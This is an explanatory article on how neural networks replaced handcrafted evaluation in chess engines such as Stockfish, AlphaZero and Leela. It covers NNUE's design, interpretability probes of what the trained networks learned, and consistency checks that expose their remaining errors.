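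A year later, DeepChess used the encoding Lai had advised against, with 768 inputs for the pieces and five for castling rights and the side to move. David and colleagues took 3.9 million positions from computer games and trained the network to compare two at a time, one from a game White had won and one from a game White had lost. Pairing the positions gave them trillions of training examples from a modest number of games.

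The network picked the position from White's win 98% of the time. That figure probably overstates its accuracy, because the network may have trained on other positions from the games used for validation. The researchers took ten positions from each game and describe setting aside individual positions, not whole games, for validation.

DeepChess replaced the evaluation function in Falcon, a grandmaster-level program, with a neural network. Even a smaller network trained to imitate the original one was four times slower than Falcon's own evaluation. With equal time, the new version scored 51.5–48.5 against the original Falcon over 100 games, which is too close to show which was stronger. With four times as much time, it won 63.5–36.5. The network judged positions better, but at equal time Falcon's deeper search made up for the difference.

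### AlphaZero against Stockfish

David and colleagues also wrote that Monte Carlo search, which had just led to a breakthrough in Go, was not applicable to chess because chess is too tactical. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it in chess the following year. The search repeatedly follows a line of moves to a new position, where the network estimates the result. It then includes that estimate in the running average for every move along the line. It favours moves with a high average, a high policy output and few visits so far.

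According to Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, training took nine hours but used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the games. The network trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions, counting repeats. The inputs described the board using only the rules of the game.

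AlphaZero won the first match against Stockfish 64–36, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, as reported in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions in a statement printed by Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess*. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into deciding when it should spend more time on a move. The version of Stockfish was a year old and had too little memory for its number of search threads. Romstad expected many more draws under normal conditions and called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero ran on a supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop.

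DeepMind's 2018 paper reported a new match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish 8, which had won the 2016 computer championship, now managed its own time and ran on 44 processor cores, as in the championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018) gives the score as 574.5–425.5, which corresponds to a lead of 52 Elo. AlphaZero also won matches against a January 2018 development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book, and it still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time.

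This answered most of Romstad's objections, but not fully the one about hardware. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 CPU cores. Stockfish can't use TPUs, and AlphaZero would be very slow without them, so no machine is neutral between the two. The match also can't show how much of AlphaZero's lead came from its evaluation, because the engines searched differently too. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million.

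### A network for a fast search

Yu Nasu found a way to use a network without giving up the fast search. The design, NNUE, came from shogi, and shogi programmers ported it to Stockfish. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, describes the chess version, which evaluates a position as follows:

1. Each input is a yes-or-no statement about one king and one other piece, such as "own king on e1, own knight on b1". There are 64 squares for the king, 10 kinds of other piece (five for each side) and 64 squares for the piece, which makes 40,960 statements. The network uses one set for White's king and another for Black's, for a total of 81,920 inputs. At most 30 in each set can be true at once.
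2. The first layer has 256 units for each set. Every input has a list of 256 weights, one for each unit, and the program adds up the lists for the inputs that are true.
3. It sets any total below 0 to 0 and any total above 1 to 1. This step lets the units detect combinations, as in the example of the doubled pawns.
4. The 512 results, with those of the side to move first, go through two layers of 32 units and then to a single output, the score.

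The saving comes from the second step. If White plays a knight from b1 to c3, only one piece has moved. With $v$ for the totals of the 256 units in White's set and $w$ for an input's list of weights, the program computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v_{\text{old}} - w_{\text{Ke1, Nb1}} + w_{\text{Ke1, Nc3}}$$

It does the same for Black's set, so the move takes 1,024 additions and subtractions. Recalculating the first layer in full would take about 21 million multiplications. A king move takes more work because it changes all the inputs in that king's set, but kings seldom move while the board is full. The later layers need a full calculation every time, but they have only about 17,000 weights, and ordinary processors can multiply dozens of small whole numbers at once.

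More than 99% of the network's weights are therefore in the layer that takes little computation to update. Earlier researchers had parts of this idea. David and colleagues saved time by skipping inputs that were zero, and Lai had suggested reusing intermediate results between similar positions. Klein knows of no good theoretical reason for describing every piece in relation to a king. The encoding comes from shogi, where players build elaborate fortifications around their kings, and it turned out to work for chess too.

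### Why a slower evaluation made Stockfish stronger

The network still took longer to evaluate a position than the handcrafted formula. On Klein's computer, Stockfish 11 searched about 7.5 million positions per second, while Stockfish 12, the first release with a network, searched about 4.6 million. For a larger machine, cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) reports a drop from 100 million to 50 million.

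| Program | What the network receives | Speed compared with handcrafted programs |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroChess | 175 hand-designed features | Evaluation about 100 times slower |
| Giraffe | 363 inputs, including attackers and defenders | Search less than 10 times slower |
| DeepChess | 773 yes-or-no inputs | Evaluation 4 times slower |
| AlphaZero | The board, encoded from the rules | About 1,000 times fewer positions per second |
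| Stockfish 12 | 81,920 king-and-piece inputs | 1.6 to 2 times fewer positions per second |

Losing half the speed costs Stockfish less than it sounds. If each extra half-move multiplies the number of positions by about 1.5, as in Stockfish 15.1, searching half as many positions costs

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.5} \approx 1.7$$

half-moves of depth. The network only had to improve the evaluation by more than one or two extra half-moves of search would have done. Much of what the handcrafted formula got wrong was long-term, where a little more depth doesn't help.

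Klein gives examples from a game that AlphaZero, playing White, won against Stockfish 8. In one position where AlphaZero was a pawn down, Stockfish 8 and 11 rated Black slightly better, by 0.12 and 0.13, while Stockfish 12 rated the position equal. In a later ending, Stockfish 8 gave 0.00, Stockfish 11 gave White +0.25 and Stockfish 12 gave White +1.04. But Stockfish 12's network wasn't always better. It still favored a rook move that Stockfish 14 identified as Black's decisive mistake, and it detected the problem only a few moves further on. These positions illustrate the change but don't measure it, because all three come from one game and were chosen for Stockfish 8's errors. A commentator had picked the first two because Stockfish 8 misjudged them, and Klein found the third by using Stockfish 14 to look for Stockfish 8's biggest mistake.

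The test games from 2020 measure the network's effect, because both sides used the same program and differed only in the evaluation. The network led by about 90 Elo. Stockfish 12 as a whole was about 130 Elo stronger than Stockfish 11, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*. The release also included other changes, some of which adapted the rest of the engine to the network. Stockfish's developers expected Stockfish 12 to win at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against its predecessor, where a pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed.

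The developers still have to weigh accuracy against speed. In August 2026 they adopted a slightly slower network because "the better eval prevails" in very long games, according to the change log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026).

### Removing the handcrafted evaluation

Stockfish 12 used its network only in positions with fairly balanced material. The developers added this rule, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020), on the same day they added the network to the code. If one side is a queen ahead, a crude score is good enough and the time is better spent on search. Stockfish 12 kept the handcrafted evaluation for these lopsided positions, but nobody developed it further.

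In 2023 the developers deleted it. Their explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, says that it made up roughly 25% of Stockfish's code and was probably the best of its kind. They tested the deletion in three matches of 100,000 games each:

| Wins without it | Losses | Draws | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,916 | 25,592 | 49,492 | −2.35 ± 1.1 |
| 25,010 | 25,512 | 49,478 | −1.74 ± 1.0 |
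| 25,673 | 26,162 | 48,165 | −1.70 ± 0.9 |

The loss was small but real, since none of the margins reaches zero. The developers accepted it because they no longer wanted to maintain so much code for about 2 Elo, and they expected the loss to shrink in longer games. According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. That figure applies to an engine that uses only the old formula. Removing the formula lowered Stockfish's rating by only about 2 Elo because it still had a use in just a few positions.

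Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version since the network arrived to ship without the handcrafted evaluation. According to the commit that removed it, there had been five releases with the network by then. These were versions 12 to 16, and all five still contained the old code. An edit to the Chess Programming Wiki incorrectly dates the removal to Stockfish 16.

The developers hoped the deletion might lead to faster, though less accurate, networks for some positions. Version 16.1 already had a second, smaller network of this kind for easily decided positions. The developers retired it in Stockfish 19 because it had misjudged some of the positions it was supposed to handle.

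### Threats and pawn pairs

Another reason the developers had kept the old code was that they thought it might suggest further inputs for the network, but they wrote in the 2023 commit that this "did not materialize". Two years later they added inputs based on threats, one of the oldest ideas in the handcrafted evaluation.

The change log in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) describes the threat inputs, in simplified form, as pairs of pieces in which the first attacks the square the second stands on. For example, if a white knight is on f5 and a black queen is on d6, the input for that pair is on. Several other engines had tried the idea first, and the Stockfish version took more than half a year of work and a discussion of over 11,000 messages. In the three tests it had to pass, the new network gained about 2, 4 and 7 Elo, with the larger gains in the slower games. These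 figures are rough, because the tests stopped as soon as the result was clear, and such tests tend to overstate the gain. The threat inputs reached users in 2026 in Stockfish 18, which was up to 46 Elo stronger than Stockfish 17, though it also had a better search and more training data.

These inputs add no new information, because the squares of the pieces already determine what attacks what. They probably help because a small network has too few units to work out all the attacks itself. One hidden unit could detect that a white rook on a1 attacks a black queen on a8. It would add 1 for each of the two pieces, subtract 1, and subtract another 1 for each piece on the six squares between them. But a queen alone can attack one square from another in 1,456 ways on an empty board, and a network with a few hundred units can't use a separate unit for every possible threat. Lai had supplied Giraffe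 with attackers and defenders for much the same reason.

Some of the new inputs turned out to be unnecessary. In February 2026 the developers removed those for attacks on a king, which made the network 13 MB smaller (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026). In April they added inputs for pawns that push against other pawns (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). That network took 123,756 games to pass the slower of its two tests, with a gain of only about 1.4 Elo. The release notes for Stockfish 19 list both the removal of redundant threat inputs and the addition of inputs for pairs of pawns.

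People are again choosing chess concepts for Stockfish, but they no longer decide what those concepts are worth. Robert Hyatt penalised blocked pawns in Crafty because he thought blocked positions were bad for the program. In Stockfish, an input for two pawns that block each other only indicates that they are there, and developers can't attach a penalty to it. Training sets the input's weights in the first layer, and the later layers can make the same blocked pawns count for White in one position, for Black in another and for nothing in a third.

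The choice of inputs can still limit a network. Two different positions could have the same values for all 175 of NeuroChess's features, and the network then had to give them the same score. Stockfish's threat and pawn inputs can't cause this problem, because the network also receives the square of every piece. If one of these inputs is useless, training can give it weights near zero, and the main drawback is that it uses some memory and slows the network down.

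## What the trained networks represent

Crafty's source code listed an explicit bonus of 0.24 pawns for a rook on an open file. A neural network has no such entry. If it has learned that open files help rooks, that knowledge is spread over many unlabelled weights, and researchers have to test for it. Stockfish's old evaluation formula gave them a ready-made list of concepts to look for.

### Reading a concept from a network

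The usual test is a *probe*, a simple model that predicts a concept from a network's internal activity. Researchers run many positions through the network and record the numbers that one layer produces. They label each position with the concept's value, such as the mobility score from Stockfish's formula, and fit a weighted sum of the recorded numbers to these labels, leaving the network unchanged. Then they check the fit on other positions.

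The standard measure of success is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c-\hat c)^2}{\sum (c-\bar c)^2}$$

where $c$ is the true value of the concept, $\hat c$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar c$ is the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

The doubled pawns from the previous section show why a probe's score needs a baseline. Suppose the four combinations of pawn or no pawn on e3 and e4 are equally common. The hidden unit $h$ is 1 only when both pawns are present, so a probe given $h$ gets an $r^2$ of 1. But a probe given only the two squares can predict $0.5x_3 + 0.5x_4 - 0.25$, which gets an $r^2$ of 0.67. The rise from 0.67 to 1 is the evidence that the network computes doubled pawns.

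McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used the terms of Stockfish 8's evaluation as concepts, along with 116 more specific ones they programmed themselves, such as pins and forks. They probed all 20 layers of the network's main body at many points during a million training steps. For most concepts, they fitted each probe to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. They compared the results with probes that used only the network's input and with probes fitted to predict random numbers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers, so they penalised large weights to make each probe rely on a small part of the layer.

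AlphaZero is a good system to test for handcrafted evaluation terms because it learned only from games against itself. Finding those terms in Stockfish's first networks would be less surprising, since they learned from scores that Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation had helped to produce.

### What AlphaZero learned, and when

A probe could recover the total score from Stockfish 8's formula fairly easily from AlphaZero's network. At the tenth layer, the probe's $r^2$ was very low until about training step 16,000, exceeded 0.75 after 64,000 steps, and stopped improving around step 128,000.

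The researchers also worked in the other direction and predicted AlphaZero's value output from the concepts. For the pieces they fitted

$$\hat v = \tanh(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b)$$

where each $d$ is the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks or queens. The weights settled near the usual textbook values after about 128,000 steps. An earlier DeepMind analysis of AlphaZero, quoted by Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, put a knight at 3.05 pawns, a bishop at 3.33, a rook at 5.63 and a queen at 9.5. AlphaZero had received no piece values at all, and Shannon's 3, 3, 5 and 9 were close to what it learned.

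Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, looked at 100 randomly chosen games from each pairing of versions from different stages of training. He gave his opinion before seeing the other results.

| Training steps | Measurements of the network | Kramnik's view of its play |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to affect the value output | Crude grasp of material, loses pieces in exchanges |
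| 32,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to matter | Solid on material, underestimates attacks |
| 64,000 | Stockfish's score readable with $r^2$ above 0.75 | Better at king safety and long-term sacrifices |
| 128,000 | Piece values near the textbook ones | Much better at telling which attacks will work |

The two accounts agree well on the order in which AlphaZero learned, with material first and king safety later.

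In the fully trained network, a weighted sum of activations predicted threats, material and Stockfish's imbalance term (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces, such as two bishops) most accurately in an early layer, and the accuracy then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers either use this information and discard it or store it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Material therefore probably contributes to AlphaZero's final estimate as part of a more complicated calculation rather than as a separate term.

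The probes for pawn concepts often did badly. The score for the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop was among the weaker ones, and a few concepts scored close to zero throughout. The network may not compute these concepts, or the probes may fail to detect them. There are more pawns than any other type of piece, so a probe that can use only a few numbers may miss many of the pawns.

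The probe predicted Stockfish's total score well but left up to a quarter of the variation unexplained. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions with the largest errors. In all 12 where the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish's formula didn't have to account for this because its search plays out captures before scoring. AlphaZero's search doesn't, so its network has to account for the coming loss of the queen. The disagreement in these positions came from how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation, and is little evidence of whether Stockfish's formula evaluated chess positions well. But these 12 positions are extreme cases and can't account for most of the unexplained variation.

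### What a successful probe leaves open

A network can contain information without using it. A probe may also detect something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself. Slater found that mobility and control of space usually go together, so a probe for one could do quite well on a network that computed only the other. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't rule this out.

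*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined probes with tests of play on an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. One Hex concept is the *bridge*, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the pieces by filling the other. The researchers built positions that the program could win only by doing this, and by the end of training it passed these tests. They also ran the probes on boards with the cells scrambled in a fixed way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. Subtracting a probe's accuracy on these boards from its accuracy on normal boards removes whatever the probe can achieve without the network's knowledge of Hex.

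For Stockfish, Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), measured how much a concept was worth. They trained versions of the network on data from which they had removed every position with a certain concept. One version never saw a position in which only one side had two bishops, and another never saw one in which only one side had two knights. Each version then played 9,000 games at fixed search depths against a network trained on all the data:

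| Missing from the training data | Elo lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| One bishop each, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

Probes of the regular network detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with nearly the same accuracy, although the bishop pair was worth about twice as much Elo. For the less important concepts, a probe worked about as well on a network trained without the concept as on the regular one, so high accuracy on such a concept is weak evidence that the network learned it. The best guide to a concept's importance was how much a probe's accuracy dropped when the network was trained without that concept. For the most flexible probe, this drop had a correlation of 0.92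 with the Elo loss, compared with 0.73 for accuracy alone. Both figures are rough because they are based on only six concepts.

The altered network trained without examples of a bishop-pair advantage undervalued the second bishop, and the one trained without examples of a knight-pair advantage overvalued the second knight. Normal training corrects both errors, so the regular network has learned that a piece's value depends on which other pieces are on the board. Stockfish's hand-written imbalance term had made the same kind of correction.

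### A knight's value in context

Tang and colleagues measure what a piece $x$ is worth in a position $P$ by removing it:

$$v_x = E(P) - E(P \setminus x)$$

$E$ is Stockfish 17's score after a search to depth 20. They calculated this for 12.3 million pieces from grandmaster games played in 2023 and trained networks to predict it. (Black pieces have negative values, but the sizes are what matters here.)

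In one example, White has a knight on d6 that supports an attack on Black's king, and Black has a knight on g6, far from its best square. The predictor assigns 703 points to White's knight and 355 to Black's. Removing a pawn typically changes Stockfish's score by about 154 points, so these values equal about 4.6 and 2.3 ordinary pawns.

| | White's knight | Black's knight | Effect on White of exchanging them |
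|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Value in this position | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |

A program that used only fixed piece values would score the exchange as even, but the values in context make it a serious mistake. The −2.3 is only approximate, because removing one knight can change the value of the other. A handcrafted evaluation could reduce the gap with a bonus for advanced knights. But if the bonus is the same in every position, White gets it even when no other piece can join the attack.

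The predictor's value for a piece on a given square depends on the rest of the position. It values a black bishop on g7 at 453 points when White's pawns block its diagonal, and at 950 when the diagonal is open and the bishop takes part in an attack. A predictor given only the piece, its colour and its square values the bishop at 539 in both cases.

Over the whole dataset, these simpler predictors were off by an average of 78 points, or about half an ordinary pawn. With the full board as input, the error fell to 65. Fixed values are therefore quite accurate on average, though they can be badly wrong for a particular piece. The 16% improvement probably understates the importance of context. The network's input was a compressed board that didn't include whose turn it was, and its error was much lower, at 53, on the positions it had trained on. Pawns also make up 59% of the pieces, so the averages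 reflect pawns more than knights.

The typical values for knights and bishops, 3.29 and 3.54 pawns, are close to the textbook ones, but those for rooks and queens, 3.77 and 5.14, are much lower. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because Stockfish's scores now follow the chance of winning. A player who loses a knight is usually losing already, so losing a queen instead can't lower the chance of winning by three times as much. These values therefore depend on the unit of the score as well as on chess. They also depend on Stockfish's search, so they don't directly show what its network represents.

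### Looking ahead without a search

A piece's value can also depend on future moves. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, forcing a pawn to take it, and then checkmates with a rook on h4. Counting the knight's value wouldn't lead a program to this move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines how Leela's network finds such moves without search. The paper studies the network's policy output, which shares most of the network with the value output.

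From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. They then made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. While the stronger network processed the original position, they replaced its activity for a single square with the activity from the changed position. If this made the right move much less likely, the original activity for that square had contained information necessary for choosing the move.

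The square White would move a piece to two half-moves after the first move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Replacing its activity in the tenth layer lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same to the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the square the researchers had changed and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

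This experiment addresses part of the usual objection to probes, because Jenner and colleagues changed the network's activity and observed the effect on its choice. They also traced one route the information takes. In a part of the twelfth layer that passes information between squares, they set to zero the single number connecting the later move's square to the first move's. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified the later move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

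The puzzles were unusually hard, and the network had solved every one, so these results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether it compares different lines, as a search does. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that it can consider several lines, and that it looks as far as the seventh half-move, although a probe's accuracy is low at that depth. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that other learned preferences can override the network's look-ahead.

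Handcrafted evaluations never included a term for look-ahead, because Shannon had left tactics to the search. A network trained on targets from a search may learn some look-ahead itself, because this would help it match those targets. The Leela network in these experiments was trained on searches by an earlier version.

Other researchers have looked for concepts that nobody had listed. Lisa Schut and colleagues compared positions from AlphaZero's preferred line of play with positions from worse lines, and trained a probe to tell them apart. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) builds on this method. Pálsson and Björnsson report that Schut's team extracted concepts beyond existing human knowledge and taught them to top grandmasters. If so, AlphaZero represented chess concepts that no handcrafted term covered.

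Poupart broke Leela's internal activity into features without labelling any concepts first, and found some that seemed to represent the protection of pieces and threats by rooks. This evidence is weak because Poupart selected the examples by hand, and a probe using the features was only slightly better than guessing at telling good lines of play from poor ones.

### How wrong the old terms were

Stockfish 14.1 could still use either its network or its handcrafted evaluation, which allows a direct comparison. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, scored 100,000 positions both ways and tried to reproduce the network's scores as a weighted sum of the formula's 13 main terms. They estimated how much each term contributed to $r^2$, averaged over the possible combinations with the other terms:

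| Term | Network's score | Handcrafted score |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable (adjusts for endings that are hard to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Other five terms | 0.007 | 0.018 |

The terms' contributions to the handcrafted score add up to 1 because that score is the sum of the terms. Their contributions to the network's score add up to 0.75, but according to the paper's text, the terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's scores. These two figures are hard to reconcile, so the unexplained share could be anything from a quarter to more than half.

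The fit already optimized the weights of the 13 terms, so the remaining difference must come from the numbers and rules inside the terms, from features the formula lacks, or from effects that a sum can't express. Some of this difference may not matter for play. If the network's scores level off when one side is far ahead, a weighted sum will fit them poorly even if both evaluations rank the positions in the same order.

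The hand-specified terms mostly rewarded the right features. Other things being equal, the trained network also gave higher scores to a side with two bishops, control of an open file or connected rooks, and to a side whose opponent had doubled pawns. Its average piece values were close to the textbook ones.

King safety is the clearest case of a term that the programmers were right to include but measured badly, even though their formula counted weak squares, sheltering pawns and attacking pieces. The term contributed 0.086 to the handcrafted score but only 0.019 to the network's. The network's evaluation clearly did reflect attacks on the king. When Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions where the two evaluations favoured different sides, the handcrafted one often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king at once, while the network's was more realistic.

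The network also detected forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote, which the handcrafted program could find only by searching. Leaving these to the search was reasonable when evaluations had to be simple and fast, so their absence from the handcrafted evaluation was more an omission than a mistake.

The evidence suggests that the rest is due more to missing context than to wrong ideas. A knight is worth about three pawns on average, but in one position Tang and colleagues examined, one knight was worth twice as much as the other. The Deep Blue team had reached a similar conclusion about rooks on open files. However, nobody has measured how much of the network's Elo advantage comes from context. One test would be to fit the network's score with Stockfish's old terms multiplied by one another as well as added, and see how much more of the score the fit reproduces. McGrath and colleagues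 and Pálsson and Björnsson only added the terms.

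## Errors that remain in learned evaluations

A person who disagrees with Stockfish about a chess position is usually wrong, so it is hard to find mistakes by examining its scores one at a time. But comparing two scores can expose an error even when nobody knows the right value of either position. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, turning the board around changes nothing that matters under the rules. An engine that gives different scores before and after the turn must be wrong at least once. If both positions have the true value $v$, then

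$$\max\big(|f(P)-v|,\ |f(P')-v|\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,|f(P)-f(P')|$$

so a gap of 0.5 between the scores means that at least one of them is off by 0.25 or more.

### Four checks on Leela

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested Leela Chess Zero in this way. Three of the checks used positions from master games, and the fourth used randomly generated pawnless boards with the same four pieces on each side. Leela searched 400 positions for each score.

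| Check | Scores that should agree | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | A pawnless board before and after turning or reflecting it | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | Before and after the engine's own best move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | Before and after the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | A position and the same one with the two sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

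Leela's scores run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a gap of 0.05 corresponds to 2.5 percentage points in the expected score of a game. The 20.2% figure overstates how often any single transformation produces a large gap, because the researchers transformed each board in seven ways and recorded the largest gap. Pawnless boards are also rare in real games. Leela did best at position mirroring, probably because its network receives every position from the point of view of the side to move, which makes the original and mirrored inputs nearly identical.

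Gaps above 0.5 appeared on only about 180 of the 200,000 pawnless boards, but errors of that size can lose games. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, Leela gave Black no chance, because White could now checkmate.

An evaluation can pass all four checks and still be wrong. The constant score that Samuel described would pass them, and so would a program that rates a fortress as three pawns better for White, as long as it makes the same mistake after every move and when the sides are swapped.

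More search makes Leela more consistent, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with 3,200 positions searched per score, eight times as many as before. The share of gaps above 0.05 fell from 19.5% to 6.5%, and the share above 0.25 fell from 0.2% to 0.03%. On average, each doubling of the search removed about 30% of the smaller failures and nearly half of the larger ones. With no search at all, 53.9% of the tested positions had a gap above 0.05 and 3.2% had a gap above 0.5, so the original search was already compensating for many of the network's inconsistencies.

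Testing random boards is also an inefficient way to find the worst cases. Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm that kept the boards with the largest gaps under a half-turn, altered them slightly and tested them again. With 1,600 positions per score, random testing of 50,000 boards found gaps above 0.5 on 0.05% of them, or about 25 boards. Three runs of the genetic algorithm found gaps that large on 0.2% to 0.5% of boards, or 100 to 250, though it found fewer small gaps than random testing. The failure rate on random positions is therefore a poor guide to how many serious errors a deliberate search can find.

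These checks work on anything that evaluates chess positions. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) applied similar ones to six general-purpose language models of that year, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. One check used 500 pairs, each made up of a pawnless position and the same position rotated 180 degrees. Even the most consistent model scored the two positions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The models often wrongly called the rotated positions illegal.

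### Handcrafted and learned evaluations at equal strength

Stockfish 15.1, like version 14.1, could run with either evaluation, so Fluri and colleagues ran the checks on both. To make the versions equally strong, they adjusted how many positions each could search until it scored about 50% against Leela over at least 1,000 games. The network version needed about 81,000 positions per move. The handcrafted version needed about 4.1 million, or 50 times as many. (One passage in the paper gives 1.4 million instead.) They then tested the handcrafted version again with only 81,000. The table shows how often the gap exceeded 0.25:

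| Check | Network, 81,000 positions | Handcrafted, 4.1 million | Handcrafted, 81,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended move | 5.1% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Position mirroring | 4.7% | 1.4% | 4.5% |
| Forced move | 2.8% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
| Board transformation | 3.6% | 1.2% | 12.4% |

At equal strength, the handcrafted version had fewer gaps of this size on every check. It did worse only on small gaps after forced moves, where 15.6% exceeded 0.05, compared with 11.1% for the network.

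With equal search, this advantage disappeared. The handcrafted version was roughly level with the network on two checks, failed twice as often after forced moves, and failed more than three times as often on transformed boards. Its better results at equal strength therefore most likely came from the extra search. Fluri and colleagues call this slight evidence. Equal search isn't quite equal time, because the handcrafted evaluation is faster to compute, but with equal time it would have searched at most about twice as many positions, not 50 times as many.

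These rates also reflect errors of the search. A handcrafted formula can't fail position mirroring on its own, because swapping the two sides only reverses the sign of its score. The handcrafted version still had a gap above 0.25 in 4.5% of positions, so those gaps must have come from the search.

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues found in Stockfish's source code why it can score a position and its mirror image differently. The program lists legal moves in an order that depends on the squares involved, so the order changes in a mirrored position and the selective search follows different lines. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish 15 gave White +0.66 at a depth of 20 half-moves. With the sides swapped, it should have given −0.66 but gave −2.17. One half-move deeper, the two scores agreed within the researchers'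 tolerance.

Martin and colleagues then edited the program so that it examined both positions' moves in the same order. At a depth of ten half-moves, this eliminated over 95% of the differences in random positions. At 20 half-moves it eliminated only 10%, though it reduced about half to below 0.4 pawns. In positions from real games, differences of more than 0.3 pawns were already very rare at that depth.

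The handcrafted version's 12.4% on transformed boards probably does reflect its formula. Crafty, for example, gave a bonus of 0.3 pawns for a rook on the seventh rank. On a board without pawns, that rank is no better than the second, but rotating the board 180 degrees moves the rook to the second rank and removes the bonus. Any evaluation with terms like this will change its score when the board is rotated.

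Neither comparison measures accuracy. With 81,000 positions each, the network version would win a large majority of games against the handcrafted version, even though they were about equally consistent on half of the checks.

### Solved endgames

For positions with few pieces, researchers can compare an engine's moves with the exact tables. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) did this for Leela in *On the Road to Perfection?*, counting a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Across six kinds of four-piece ending, totaling 20.6 million positions, the policy output of a well-trained network made 47,581 mistakes, or 0.23%. Adding 400 steps of search per move reduced this to 714.

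The value output caused some of the remaining mistakes. In one ending, the policy output slightly favoured a winning pawn move, but the value output gave a higher score to a king move that only draws. Leela chose the king move with searches of up to 1,600 steps, and settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700.

Leela also made more mistakes in less common kinds of position. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the tested positions are draws. The policy output made a mistake in 2% of those draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Leela may have seen too few such draws in training, but Haque and colleagues didn't count how many the training data contained.

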